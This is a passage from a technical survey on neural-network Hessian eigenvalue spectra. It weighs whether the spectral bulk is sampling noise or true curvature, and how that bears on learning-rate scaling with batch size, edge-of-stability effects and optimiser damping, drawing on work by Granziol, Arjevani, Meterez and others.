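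Quadrupling the number of examples, n, halves the bulk's width if the bulk is pure sampling noise and doesn't change it if the bulk is real curvature. If the bulk is a mixture, the mean square of its eigenvalues is m + v/n, where m comes from structure and v/n from noise, and the two contribute equally at n = v/m. Suppose the mean square falls from 5 to 2 as n grows from 1,000 to 4,000. Then v is 4,000 and m is 1, so noise makes up 80% of the mean square at 1,000 examples, 50% at 4,000 and 9% at 40,000. The same network's bulk can therefore be mostly noise when measured on a batch and mostly structure when measured on a large dataset.

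Outliers can hide this effect, as the two-weight network of the first section shows. Let its inputs be standard Gaussian, and let each target equal its input plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the true eigenvalues are 2 and 0. A sample of n examples gives one eigenvalue near 2 and another equal to the average of input times target noise, which is typically about 1/√n in size. This second eigenvalue is the measured curvature in the flat direction, so that curvature is pure noise and is negative half the time. But the mean squared eigenvalue is 2 + 5/n, so with 100 examples noise accounts for only 2% of it.

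The remedy is to estimate the outlier directions on separate data and remove them from Hₙ before taking the mean square. The formula still holds for what is left, because the removed directions do not depend on the sample used to compute Hₙ. In the example, only the flat direction is left, and its mean square is 1/n, as expected for pure noise.

With two independent samples, one can answer this at a single n. If H₁ and H₂ are their Hessians and H is the Hessian with unlimited data, the errors in H₁ and H₂ are unrelated, so the trace of H₁H₂ averages to the trace of H². The structural share of the mean squared eigenvalue is therefore the average of (H₁u)·(H₂u) over random vectors u, divided by the average of |H₁u|². Each vector requires two Hessian-vector products.

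The number of eigenvalues near zero is distinct from the width of the bulk, and sampling can affect the two in opposite ways. In the first section's Marchenko-Pastur example, the zeros come from the small sample, and more data would remove them. In the additive-noise model with a low-rank reference, nearly all the true Hessian's eigenvalues are zero and noise spreads them out, so more data would increase the number near zero. This model assumes that the expected loss has many flat directions, so evidence for such directions does not count against it. The disputed eigenvalues are the small nonzero ones.

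### Are the negative eigenvalues noise?

Negative eigenvalues are natural candidates for noise, because the true Hessian has none at a minimum of the expected loss. Granziol, Garipov and colleagues raised the possibility in the title of a 2019 workshop paper, *The Deep Learning Limit: Are Negative Neural Network Eigenvalues Just Noise?*

The total size of a matrix's negative eigenvalues is a convex function of the matrix, so its average over sample Hessians is at least its value for the true Hessian. Mean-zero sampling error therefore adds negative curvature on average. A sample Hessian will usually have some negative eigenvalues even if the true Hessian has none.

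For one class of models, all the negative eigenvalues are noise. Arjevani calls a model well specified if the derivatives r of the loss with respect to the outputs average to zero for every input. For a classifier, this means that the predicted probabilities equal the true label probabilities given the input. In the residual matrix, r multiplies second derivatives that depend on the input but not on the label. The residual of a well-specified model therefore averages to zero, and the true Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Any residual in the Hessian of a sample of n examples is noise, and its mean square falls as 1/n.

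This substantially supports the noise view, because Papyan traced most of the bulk's energy in image classifiers to the residual. But those classifiers are probably far from well specified. A network that fits its training labels with near certainty will sometimes be confidently wrong on new images, and then r need not average to zero.

For language models, the closest thing to a test is in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025). Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues plotted Hessian spectra for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model using 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the Pile. With less data, the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum was negative. They note that ResNets and VGG networks behave the same way, and that researchers have used random-matrix models with outliers to understand this behavior.

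Sampling error would produce both changes in the observed direction, whether it made up the entire bulk or was added to a large true bulk. If the bulk were pure noise, each tenfold cut in data would widen it by a factor of 3.2. Finzi and colleagues did not report fitting their results to any such rate. Their caption also describes the model as trained on these fractions of the data. If they retrained it each time, the weights changed along with the sample, and the comparison does not isolate sampling noise.

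They also estimated the trace of the square root of the Hessian, which gives small eigenvalues much more weight than the mean square does. The estimate varied noticeably between data subsets but hardly at all between random probes, which looks like sampling noise in the bulk. However, they first added the size of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue, so a change in that one eigenvalue would alter the whole estimate.

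### The true Hessian of an image classifier

Granziol and colleagues also considered the limit of unlimited data. They argue that the true Hessian is the appropriate reference if augmentation (random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes) is so extensive that the optimiser never sees the same image twice. They report that the empirical Hessian closely resembles the true one.

This counts against the strongest version of the noise view. If sampling noise made up most of the empirical Hessian's bulk, the true Hessian's bulk would be much narrower. However, in the same work, the bulk of VGG-16's Hessian was visibly wider when computed on 128 images than on the full training set.

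The 1/n formula can reconcile the two findings. Suppose noise makes up 1% of the mean square of the bulk on all 45,000 training images. On a batch of 128, the mean square of the noise is 352 times as large and makes up 78% of the total. The additive-noise model could therefore describe the bulk of a batch Hessian well even if the empirical Hessian contained almost no noise.

Augmented images are a poor substitute for new ones, though, because copies of the same image have similar Hessians. Suppose we replace each of the N images with 100 augmented copies, and the fluctuations of any two copies of one image have correlation ρ. The noise variance is then

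(v/N) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/100).

Averaging over 100 augmented copies of each image would reduce the variance of the sampling noise a hundredfold if the copies were independent. If the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by about half, and at ρ = 0.9 by only 10%. Adding more correlated copies barely helps, because the average converges to the Hessian for all possible augmentations of the same N images. A spectrum that hardly changes under augmentation could therefore mean that there was little noise to begin with, or that the copies were too similar to remove it. Distinguishing these cases requires new images.

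### Variation within a class

Papyan explained the bulk in terms of the data. As Granziol and colleagues summarize it, the outliers come from differences between the average gradients of the classes, a "mini-bulk" between the outliers and the main bulk comes from cross-class covariance, and the main bulk comes from the covariance of gradients within classes. Papyan tested this by removing these components from the matrix and checking which part of the spectrum disappeared.

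The algebra behind the split is short. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix of one example is

Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and g_k is the gradient the loss would have if k were the label. Sort these gradients into C² groups by the true class and the candidate class k. Within each group, the average outer product is the outer product of the group's mean plus the covariance around that mean. The group means span at most C² directions, or 100 directions for ten classes. Averaging them over the wrong candidates for each true class leaves just C class means, about as many as there are outliers. Only the covariance within groups can fill millions of directions.

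The within-class gradient covariance is noise only in the sense that it carries little information about class. Two photographs of dogs produce different gradients, and would still do so if the training set were infinite. The within-class bulk is therefore part of the true Hessian, although estimates of it from a finite sample contain error.

We can estimate how large that error is. Suppose each example contributes the outer product of one gradient, and all the gradients have the same length. The sample size at which noise and structure contribute equally is then D − 1, where

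D = (sum of true eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared true eigenvalues)

is the effective number of directions. A bulk with 10,000 equal eigenvalues needs about 10,000 examples before the structure outweighs the noise. If the lengths vary, it needs more.

This estimate doesn't settle whether the bulk is sampling noise for the transformer that Meterez and colleagues measured on ten million tokens. If the model's true Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are inversely proportional to their rank throughout the spectrum, the part beyond rank one million has D ≈ 26 million. Noise would make up 73% of the mean square there if each token contributed one eigenvalue, but only 21% if each contributed ten equal ones. Both figures assume that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same passage are related, so the noise could be greater.

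### A small bulk from depth alone

Theorists can avoid sampling error by calculating the Hessian of the expected loss. *Depth, Not Data* does this for deep linear networks whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and whose target map scales all r learned directions equally. At the end of training, one group of eigenvalues is about L times as large as the other non-zero ones, where L is the number of layers, even though the data have no structure that would make some curvatures larger than others.

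The factor L is the number of layers that can make the same change. Any of the L layers can change the network's input-output map to connect a learned input direction to a learned output direction, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If only one of the two directions is learned, the other layers block the signal, and only the first or the last layer can make the change. The two-weight network is the smallest case, with two layers and a non-zero eigenvalue of 2. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio stayed close to L.

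The result proves that small non-zero eigenvalues can exist without noise or unequal data. But it doesn't explain the bulk of a real network. A ratio of L, the number of layers, is only 110 for a 110-layer network, while the eigenvalues of Meterez and colleagues' transformer span six orders of magnitude.

### Outliers and flat directions from symmetry

Arjevani explains both the flat directions and the outliers through symmetry. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a ReLU network with 12 weights, which has two hidden layers of two units each, two outputs and no biases. The data are two Gaussian clusters in the plane, one per class, with unit variance and centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network can classify them as well as possible by using one first-layer unit that is active when x₁ + x₂ is positive and another that is active when it is negative. Each feeds its own second-layer unit,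 which pushes the two outputs in opposite directions.

Now change the weights slightly. For any input, only one of these two chains of units is active. The difference between the outputs changes by

A(x₁ + x₂) − B(x₁ − x₂),

where A combines the changes to five weights along the active chain, and B is the difference between the changes to its two first-layer weights. Each chain has its own A and B, so the loss responds to only four combinations of the 12 weight changes. The other eight directions are exactly flat:

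- Four scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down.
- Two shift both outputs equally, which softmax ignores.
- Two change a connection into a unit that is switched off.

Two symmetries of the data constrain the other four directions. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of x₁ − x₂, so the A and B terms cannot mix. Reversing the signs of both inputs and swapping the labels also leaves the distribution unchanged but exchanges the two chains, so every non-zero eigenvalue occurs twice. Averaging Arjevani's formula over the two clusters gives the first row of this table, and the same calculation with biases gives the other rows.

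| Network | Weights | Zero eigenvalues | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 8 | 0.208 (twice), 0.116 (twice) |
| Biases in the hidden layers | 16 | 10 | 0.392 (twice), 0.116 (twice), 0.048 (twice) |
| Biases in all layers | 18 | 12 | 0.499, 0.392, 0.116 (twice), 0.056, 0.048 |

The final biases break the symmetry because they affect both chains. They add curvature when the two chains change the output difference in the same direction, but not when they change it in opposite directions. One of the two eigenvalues at 0.392 therefore rises to 0.499, and the other stays at 0.392. This leaves two large eigenvalues, four smaller ones and 12 zeros. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun also found two large eigenvalues in their two-cluster test, whose smallest network had 18 weights. In Arjevani's experiments, the optimiser Adam consistently reached minima of this kind, and widening the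 network mainly added flat directions.

Arjevani's regression problem, unlike this example, has a bulk of small non-zero eigenvalues. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is the sum of their positive parts. At a perfect solution with d = 100 and no biases, the network has 20,100 weights and 10,100 zero eigenvalues. By Arjevani's formula for the expected loss, another 4,850 eigenvalues equal 0.82 and 4,851 equal 0.18. The remaining 299 include one that grows as d² and others that grow as d. The clusters at 0.82 and 0.18 would remain with unlimited data, because they are eigenvalues of the expected loss's Hessian. The large eigenvalues cannot correspond to classes, because the network has a single output.

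The argument is harder to apply when the data have no exact symmetry. For a mixture of k clusters, Arjevani solves the case of perpendicular centres, where all but 2k − 1 of the eigenvalues are zero or shrink towards zero as k grows, and then treats random centres as a perturbation of perpendicular ones. But for random centres at unit distance from the origin, the matrix of centres has singular values from near 0 to near 2, whereas those of a perpendicular set all equal 1. The perturbation is about as large as the matrix it perturbs, so the numerical comparison supports the resemblance between the two spectra for 15 clusters more than perturbation theory does.

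The evidence from real images covers the last layers of a network trained on MNIST. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands when Arjevani used a measure of length in weight space that treats the ten digits alike, but the bands spread into clusters under the ordinary measure of length. Some of the spread in a measured spectrum may therefore come from how the network's weights parameterise its outputs.

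### The bulk at random initial weights

Arjevani's proof that most eigenvalues are near zero at random initial weights, mentioned in the second section, covers a network with two hidden layers of h ReLU units and two outputs. Most of its weights are the h² weights between the hidden layers. The proof considers changes to those weights that sum to zero across every row and every column, which leaves (h − 1)² directions:

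1. Relabelling the hidden units leaves the distribution of the initial weights unchanged. Averaged over initial weights, the Hessian therefore has the same curvature in all (h − 1)² directions.
2. That curvature is of order 1/h, because a middle weight affects the outputs only through weights with a typical size of √(2/h).
3. As long as no unit switches on or off, the outputs are linear in the middle weights. The residual matrix contributes nothing within these directions, so the curvature there cannot be negative.
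4. A set of non-negative numbers with a small average can contain only a few large ones. This carries the result over from the average to a single random draw.
5. The remaining directions number only a multiple of h, so they can change the count of small eigenvalues by at most a multiple of h.

For the two Gaussian clusters and h = 1,000, the network has about a million weights. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that at least 92% of the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1. The upper limit of 0.1 can shrink towards zero as h grows.

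The theorem allows any data distribution with a finite mean squared input, including one that consists of a single batch. A bulk near zero therefore appears at initialisation whether the sample is small or infinite. This conclusion also holds without symmetry, because steps 4 and 5 require only that the total curvature grow more slowly than the number of weights.

By the same theorem, at most (d + 5)h eigenvalues are negative for inputs of dimension d, which is 0.7% of the total in this example. In a semicircle centred on zero, half of the eigenvalues would be negative, so the additive-noise model with a low-rank reference and semicircle noise fails for this network at every batch size. It is still unknown how the small positive eigenvalues are distributed and how much of their spread is sampling error.

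### Why per-example Hessians can miss curvature

The 1/n test assumes that the average of the per-example Hessians approaches the Hessian of the expected loss. Arjevani points out that this assumption can fail for ReLU networks, because differentiating one example at a time misses the kinks where units switch on or off.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, a standard Gaussian input x, and the loss max(0, x − w). Each example's loss is piecewise linear in w, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink w = x. Automatic differentiation therefore returns a sampled Hessian of zero, however many examples are averaged. But the slope of the expected loss is minus the probability that x exceeds w, so the true Hessian is the Gaussian density at w, which is 0.399 at w = 0. At that point, the sampled Hessian minus the true Hessian is −0.399 in every sample, so the difference has a nonzero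 mean and does not shrink with more data.

In a finite sample, the missing curvature is in the kinks, where the slope of the average loss jumps by 1/n as w passes an example. The finite-difference method of the first section can detect these jumps if its step is long enough. With 1,000 examples and a step of 0.01 each way, it crosses about eight kinks and gives a curvature of about 0.4, with a typical error of 0.14. A much shorter step would usually cross no kinks and give an estimate of zero.

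The error affects only some of the measurements. It doesn't affect the Gauss-Newton matrix, which uses first derivatives, or networks with smooth activation functions, which have no kinks. In the residual matrix, the missing part is proportional to the average of r at the kinks, which is zero for a well-specified model. The noise in the additive-noise model also still has mean zero when the reference is the empirical Hessian, because the batch and the full dataset omit the same kind of term. But for a ReLU network such as VGG-16, the average of per-example Hessians may not converge to the true Hessian, even with unlimited new images.

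### A noise model with a true bulk

Arjevani objects that random-matrix models assume a random ensemble and do not explain what determines the spectrum at a particular set of weights. Supporters of the additive-noise model can reply that only the model's fluctuation matrix has to be random. The reference Hessian can have any spectrum, including one that symmetry or depth produces.

If free addition applies, the R transforms from the second section give the result. Let G_H be the Stieltjes transform of the reference Hessian. Adding semicircle noise of scale s gives a spectrum whose transform G satisfies

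G(z) = G_H(z − s²G(z)).

Suppose half of the true eigenvalues are at 0 and half are at 1. The two groups form one continuous bulk when s is above 0.5 and have a gap between them when it is below 0.5. If s is 1 with 1,000 examples, the gap opens at 4,000 examples. A bulk that looks smooth in a small sample could therefore split into clusters in a larger one, whereas a bulk of pure noise would only get narrower.

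This version of the model is compatible with the structural accounts, but it no longer treats the bulk as noise, and predicting the bulk's shape requires the true spectrum. The model can be tested by checking whether one reference spectrum, combined with noise that shrinks as 1/√n, fits the measurements at every sample size. Even if it does, free addition cannot hold exactly for the Gauss-Newton part, as the third section showed.

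## What does the noise model predict about learning rates and damping?

Each training step follows the gradient of one batch, so its effect depends on the curvature of that batch. If noise inflates this curvature more in smaller batches, the noise model should predict how the largest usable learning rate changes with batch size. It should also predict how far an optimiser can rely on a small measured curvature. Granziol and colleagues tested the first prediction, and Granziol and Baskerville tested the second.

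### The largest stable learning rate

Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η times the gradient. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. With λ = 100 and η = 0.015, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. At η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows by 10% per step. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for the whole network.

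Granziol and colleagues apply this argument to a single batch. A step along the batch gradient g changes the loss on that batch by about

−η|g|²(1 − ηc/2), with c = gᵀH_B g/|g|².

Here H_B is the batch Hessian and c is its curvature along g. The batch loss falls if η is below 2/c. Since c cannot exceed the top eigenvalue of H_B, the derivation uses 2 divided by that eigenvalue as the limit on η. It then applies the outlier rule for semicircle noise, which shifts a reference eigenvalue L to L + s²/L, where s² is inversely proportional to the batch size B.

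Under the noise model for SGD (plain gradient descent on batches), s²/L is much larger than L when the batch is very small. The learning rate limit is then about 2L/s², which is proportional to the batch size B, so doubling the batch allows twice the learning rate. When the batch is large, L is much larger than s²/L, and increasing the batch further barely raises the limit.

Adam divides each weight's step by e + δ, where e is the typical size of that weight's recent gradients and δ is a damping constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. Granziol and colleagues treat e as an estimate of curvature along the Hessian's eigenvectors. A direction with batch curvature λ then limits the learning rate to 2(e + δ)/λ. At the edge of the bulk, λ is 2s, so the limit is (e + δ)/s, which grows as the square root of the batch size B.

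This limit applies if Adam underestimates the curvature of some bulk direction by enough. The value of e + δ for the outlier must be at least ½(L/s + s/L) times its value for the bulk direction, or 1.67 times at L = 3s. The published condition lacks the ½ because it puts the edge at s. In VGG-16, Adam's values of e ranged from about 0.6 down to the damping constant, so ratios this large were possible. A large δ brings the ratio too close to 1 to meet the condition, so the square-root rule applies only when damping is small.

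### Why the linear rule does not follow

The linear rule works only if s²/L is much larger than L, so s must be larger than L. But the outlier rule holds only while s is smaller than L. When s is larger than L, the top eigenvalue is 2s, the edge of the bulk. The outlier rule gives a top eigenvalue of at most 2L, so once the outlier is visible, a larger batch can at most double the learning-rate limit.

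Let B* be the batch size at which s equals L. For batches that are a small part of the dataset, the semicircle model actually predicts a limit of

(2/L)/(1 + B*/B) above B*, and (1/L)√(B/B*) below it.

| Batch size | Top batch eigenvalue | Largest learning rate, as a share of 2/L | Gain from doubling the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| B*/16 | 8L | 0.13 | 41% |
| B*/4 | 4L | 0.25 | 41% |
| B* | 2L | 0.50 | 33% |
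| 4B* | 1.25L | 0.80 | 11% |
| 16B* | 1.06L | 0.94 | 3% |

The model therefore predicts that the learning rate for SGD scales with the square root of the batch size when batches are small, then plateaus. It does not predict linear scaling at any batch size.

A different kind of noise can produce the linear rule. In the sample-covariance model, a strong outlier appears near L + T/B, where T is the total curvature of the bulk. The noise term T/B can be many times L while the outlier remains visible, so the learning-rate limit grows almost linearly with B until B approaches T/L.

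### The VGG-16 experiments

Granziol and colleagues tested both rules on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, without weight decay or batch normalisation, because this network fails to train when the learning rate is too high. With SGD and a batch size of 128, the largest rate that worked was 0.01. At 0.02 the loss fell quickly and then diverged. They then scaled the rate in proportion to the batch size. Accuracy was stable until a small drop at a batch size of 1,024 (a rate of 0.08) and a larger one at 2,048. At 4,096 the network did not train. They saw a similar pattern with batch normalisation, and in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and on small ImageNet images.

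For Adam, the largest stable learning rate at a batch size of 128 was 0.0004. Scaling this rate with the square root of the batch size gave nearly the same training curves and validation errors down to a batch size of 16, but training was slightly unstable at 8.

They also tried each rule on the other optimiser. SGD with square-root scaling trained poorly and diverged as the batch size shrank. Adam with linear scaling diverged as soon as the batch size doubled. It did train with smaller batches, but its test error rose from about 38% to 42.7% at the lowest learning rate.

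These controls are good evidence that the two optimisers scale differently on this network. However, the SGD control contradicts the semicircle model. The model predicts that the learning-rate limit falls no faster than √B as the batch size B shrinks, so a stable rate should remain stable when scaled down with √B, but it did not. Results at larger batch sizes also contradict the model. The limit at a batch size of 128 was below 0.02, so the model predicts a limit below 0.057 at 1,024, yet the network trained at 0.08.

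Granziol and colleagues also compared two learning rates at a batch size of 1,024. The linear rule's rate of 0.08 gave a test accuracy of 65.4%, while the square-root rule's rate of 0.028 gave 62.5%, even though that run fit the training set slightly better. They take similar validation errors as a sign that two runs follow similar paths through weight space. But smaller learning rates often lead to worse generalisation at a fixed batch size, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the linear rule than the divergence.

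The Adam argument also requires Adam to estimate the sharpest directions well. A test of this with δ set to 1 found that the largest stable learning rate was 0.01 for SGD, 0.12 for Adam and 0.32 for K-FAC. Momentum can explain most of Adam's advantage over SGD. All three optimisers used a momentum of 0.9, but standard implementations of SGD add each new gradient to the running total in full, while Adam gives it a weight of 0.1. On a quadratic loss, this weighting raises the largest stable rate from 3.8/λ to 38/λ. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) cites a matching observation that the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian hovers around 38/η in full-batch Adam. Adam would therefore have a tenfold advantage even if its estimates contained no information about curvature.

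### Gradient noise and linear stability

The usual explanation of the linear rule is based on gradient noise. If we train on a fixed number of examples in batches of size B, the number of steps is proportional to 1/B, and the noise in each step has variance proportional to η²/B. Total progress is then proportional to η/B and total noise variance to (η/B)², so keeping η/B constant preserves both. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, describe a more formal version that treats training as a random process in continuous time.

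Granziol and colleagues object that this gives no reason to keep the noise constant and does not determine what the learning rate should be. It also leaves out the curvature limit, which remains when the batch is the whole dataset and there is no sampling noise. They add that it yields no clear rule for Adam, but later work has derived one. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) recounts an argument that the noise variance of Adam's updates is proportional to η²/B, so keeping it constant requires η to grow as √B. This argument gives the same square-root rule without using the Hessian. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) warns that the standard method of estimating the largest useful batch size from gradient noise assumes SGD, whereas developers train language models with Adam.

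Linear stability theory explains the linear rule through random curvature, without using the top eigenvalue of a batch. Take a single weight whose curvature varies between batches with mean L and variance v/B. On average, each step multiplies its squared distance from the minimum by

1 − 2ηL + η²(L² + v/B),

which is below 1 if η is less than

2/(L + v/(BL)).

This limit has the same form as the one from the outlier rule, with v/B in place of s², but it holds at every batch size. It therefore grows linearly with B while B is well below v/L², and levels off at 2/L. In linear regression with P independent standard Gaussian inputs, the same calculation gives a limit of 2/(1 + (P + 1)/B). With 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.002 for a batch of one, 0.02 for a batch of ten and 1 for a batch of 1,001, and it never exceeds 2. Meterez and colleagues credit two groups with showing in 2018 that the largest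 stable learning rate grows linearly up to a critical batch size.

This kind of calculation gives an odd result for semicircle noise around a low-rank Hessian. A direction that is flat on average has no average curvature to pull the weights back, but each batch has random curvature. If each batch is an independent sample, the average squared distance therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η²s² per step at every learning rate. At L = 3s, the supposed stability limit is 0.6/s, where the average squared distance grows by 36% per step. Gauss-Newton noise does not cause this problem, because it is zero in directions where the average Gauss-Newton curvature is zero.

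The VGG-16 runs cannot distinguish the gradient-noise explanation from linear stability, because both predict linear scaling for SGD in small batches. Both also predict the failure at large batches once we add the ordinary curvature limit to the gradient-noise argument.

### Curvature adapts to the learning rate

So far L has been fixed, but the learning rate η changes the curvature of the region that training reaches. In full-batch gradient descent, the top Hessian eigenvalue typically rises to 2/η and then stays near it, which is called the edge of stability. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found a counterpart for SGD. It defines Batch Sharpness as the average of gᵀH_B g over batches, divided by the average of |g|². In image classifiers trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there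 across batch sizes and learning rates. The top eigenvalue of the full loss settled below 2/η, and was lowest with the smallest batches.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, propose that this gap arises because gradient noise makes the weights oscillate more widely along the top eigenvector. The wider oscillation then pushes the weights more strongly towards flatter regions through the third-order terms of the loss.

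The formula for the change in batch loss implies that an average step stops lowering the loss of its own batch when Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η. Granziol and colleagues' starting point therefore describes SGD well. Their next step, replacing the curvature along the gradient with an outlier formula that has a fixed L, is doubtful.

Adaptation probably contributed to the VGG-16 results, in which the largest stable learning rate rose more than fourfold between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. If L is fixed, the sample-covariance model can explain this increase only if the total bulk curvature is at least 770 times the top eigenvalue. A smaller total would be enough if the run with the higher rate moved to a flatter region. The case against the semicircle model at large batch sizes also assumes the same L in both runs, so adaptation weakens that case too.

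### Two edges of stability in a language model

Meterez and colleagues removed the effect of adaptation by fixing the curvature. They took checkpoints of their 168-million-parameter transformer at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, replaced the loss around each one with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix, and froze Adam's rescaling. From each checkpoint they continued training on the quadratic, with the learning rate and the batch size each multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4, and counted how many of ten runs with different random data orders diverged.

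For models trained with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the boundary between stable and unstable settings was diagonal, so halving the batch required halving the learning rate to keep training stable. Meterez and colleagues call this boundary the stochastic edge of stability. At 1,024 sequences the boundary was flat, so only the learning rate mattered, as in full-batch training. Most checkpoints were within a factor of two of the boundary, and halving the learning rate always made training stable. With a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one, the model with the largest batch was near both edges.

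This is what linear stability theory predicts, with one exception. Halving both the learning rate and the batch size made some stable settings unstable, which cannot happen if the average squared distance from the minimum decides stability. That average can be misleading because rare events dominate it. In the paper's example, a weight has a curvature of 1 or 3 with equal probability at each step, and η is 1. Each step therefore multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 0 or −2. The average squared distance doubles every step, but the weight almost certainly reaches the minimum within a few steps.

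Meterez and colleagues studied only one model size, and they had to remove the 1% of sequences with the largest rescaled curvature because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

The diagonal boundary is a problem for the random-matrix derivation of Adam's rule, which holds the rescaling fixed and predicts that the limit on the learning rate η grows as √B. When the rescaling was frozen, the measured limit grew in proportion to B. A better explanation of the square root is that the rescaling changes with the batch size. When noise dominates the gradients, their typical size e falls as 1/√B. If the limit on η/e grows as B, then the limit on η grows as B × 1/√B = √B. Where noise contributes little to e, the limit on η should grow linearly, and beyond the critical batch size it should stop growing.

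### How Adam's best learning rate scales in practice

Recent experiments give different exponents. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that for a language model with 30 million parameters, the best learning rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024, whereas the square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), the best rate after five billion tokens was 0.001 at a batch of 32, 0.003 at 128 and 0.01 at 512, which is faster than square-root growth. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 and called it consistent with the square-root rule for Adam, although 0.5 is more than two error margins away.

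Dang and colleagues compared 216 combinations of scaling rules for a language model, using Adam for the embeddings and output layer and the optimiser Muon for the other weight matrices. As the batch size grew from 128,000 to two million tokens, the best combination left both learning rates unchanged. For an image classifier, the best combination used square-root scaling.

| Experiment | Increase in batch size | Increase in best learning rate | Exponent |
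|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, language model | 16-fold | none | 0 |
| *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* | 1,024-fold | about 3-fold | 0.16 |
| *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* | fitted over a range | fitted over a range | 0.62 |
| *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* | 16-fold | 10-fold | 0.83 |

These are the rates with the lowest loss, whereas Granziol and colleagues predicted the largest stable rates. The two were close in the transformer of Meterez and colleagues, since the tuned runs were near the edge of stability. The range of exponents therefore counts against a universal square-root rule, whether the rule is derived from random matrices or from gradient noise. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes a theory in which the best rate even falls once the batch exceeds a size set by the gradient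 noise.

Dang and colleagues suggest that no single exponent suits every direction. In a noisy quadratic model, they tuned the learning rate separately for each direction, using an optimiser that follows only the sign of the averaged gradient. The best rate grew roughly as √B where noise was strong relative to curvature, and closer to linearly with B where curvature was strong.

They tested this idea on a language model by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training, with square-root scaling of the learning rate. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting loss gap over the next 8% of training. Using 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%. Granziol and colleagues also expected outliers and bulk to scale differently, but the mechanism here is gradient noise, so the result does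 not require the Hessian's bulk to be noise.

### Damping as shrinkage

An optimiser that uses curvature divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the estimated eigenvalue. It adds a damping constant δ to the estimate to avoid enormous steps where the estimate is close to zero, so the learning rate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ becomes η/(λ + δ). The flattest directions get a rate 1 + λ₁/δ times as high as the sharpest, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue. With λ₁ = 10, this ratio is 2 at δ = 10 and 10,001 at δ = 0.001.

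Granziol and Baskerville argue that small damping amplifies noise. In the semicircle model, the batch eigenvector of an outlier points partly along the true one, but bulk eigenvectors carry no information about the true Hessian. An optimiser with small damping takes its largest relative steps in the bulk directions. They conjecture that this is why Adam often generalises worse than SGD on images.

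Damping reduces the influence of small measured curvatures on the learning rate and barely changes the influence of large ones. Without damping, directions with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.01 have learning rates that differ tenfold. With δ = 0.1, those rates differ by 9%, while the rates for curvatures of 10 and 20 still differ by a factor of almost two.

The connection to statistics is an algebraic identity. With β = 1/(1 + δ),

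1/(λ + δ) = β/(βλ + 1 − β).

Damping therefore has the same effect as moving every eigenvalue part of the way towards 1 and multiplying the learning rate by β. For example, when δ = 0.25, β is 0.8 and eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 6 become 0.2, 1 and 5. Statisticians call this linear shrinkage and use it on sample covariance matrices, whose eigenvalues are too spread out. In the first section's Marchenko-Pastur example, where all the true eigenvalues were equal, moving the sample eigenvalues to their average would have removed the error completely.

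### How much damping?

To choose δ, Granziol and Baskerville minimise the mean squared eigenvalue of the difference between the shrunken batch Hessian and the true Hessian. The noise has mean zero, so this error is

β²s² + (1 − β)²D,

where D is the mean squared distance of the true eigenvalues from 1. The minimum is at δ = s²/D. If the true Hessian has low rank, nearly all its eigenvalues are zero, D is close to 1, and the best damping is simply s². This is their formula.

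The formula depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every curvature by 10, so the damping should also grow tenfold, but s² grows a hundredfold. This happens because 1 was chosen arbitrarily as the value towards which eigenvalues move. With a different target c, and D measured from c, the best damping is cs²/D, or s²/c for a low-rank Hessian. Almost any damping is therefore optimal for some c. Using the average eigenvalue as the target, as statisticians often do, makes the damping scale correctly with the loss. For any target, the best damping should fall as one over the batch size, because s² does. The experiments below did not test this prediction.

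### Generalisation experiments

The first experiment was logistic regression on 1,000 MNIST digits. Granziol and Baskerville estimated the sharpest directions with 50 Lanczos steps and used them to rescale the gradient. Lower damping hurt test accuracy. Dividing the steps in the sharp directions by 3 or 10 also hurt it, and did more harm on test data than on training data.

They then increased Adam's damping in larger networks, to 0.005 for VGG-16 and 0.0001 for ResNet-50:

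| Test accuracy | SGD | Adam, small damping | Adam, larger damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 61.9% | 65.5% |
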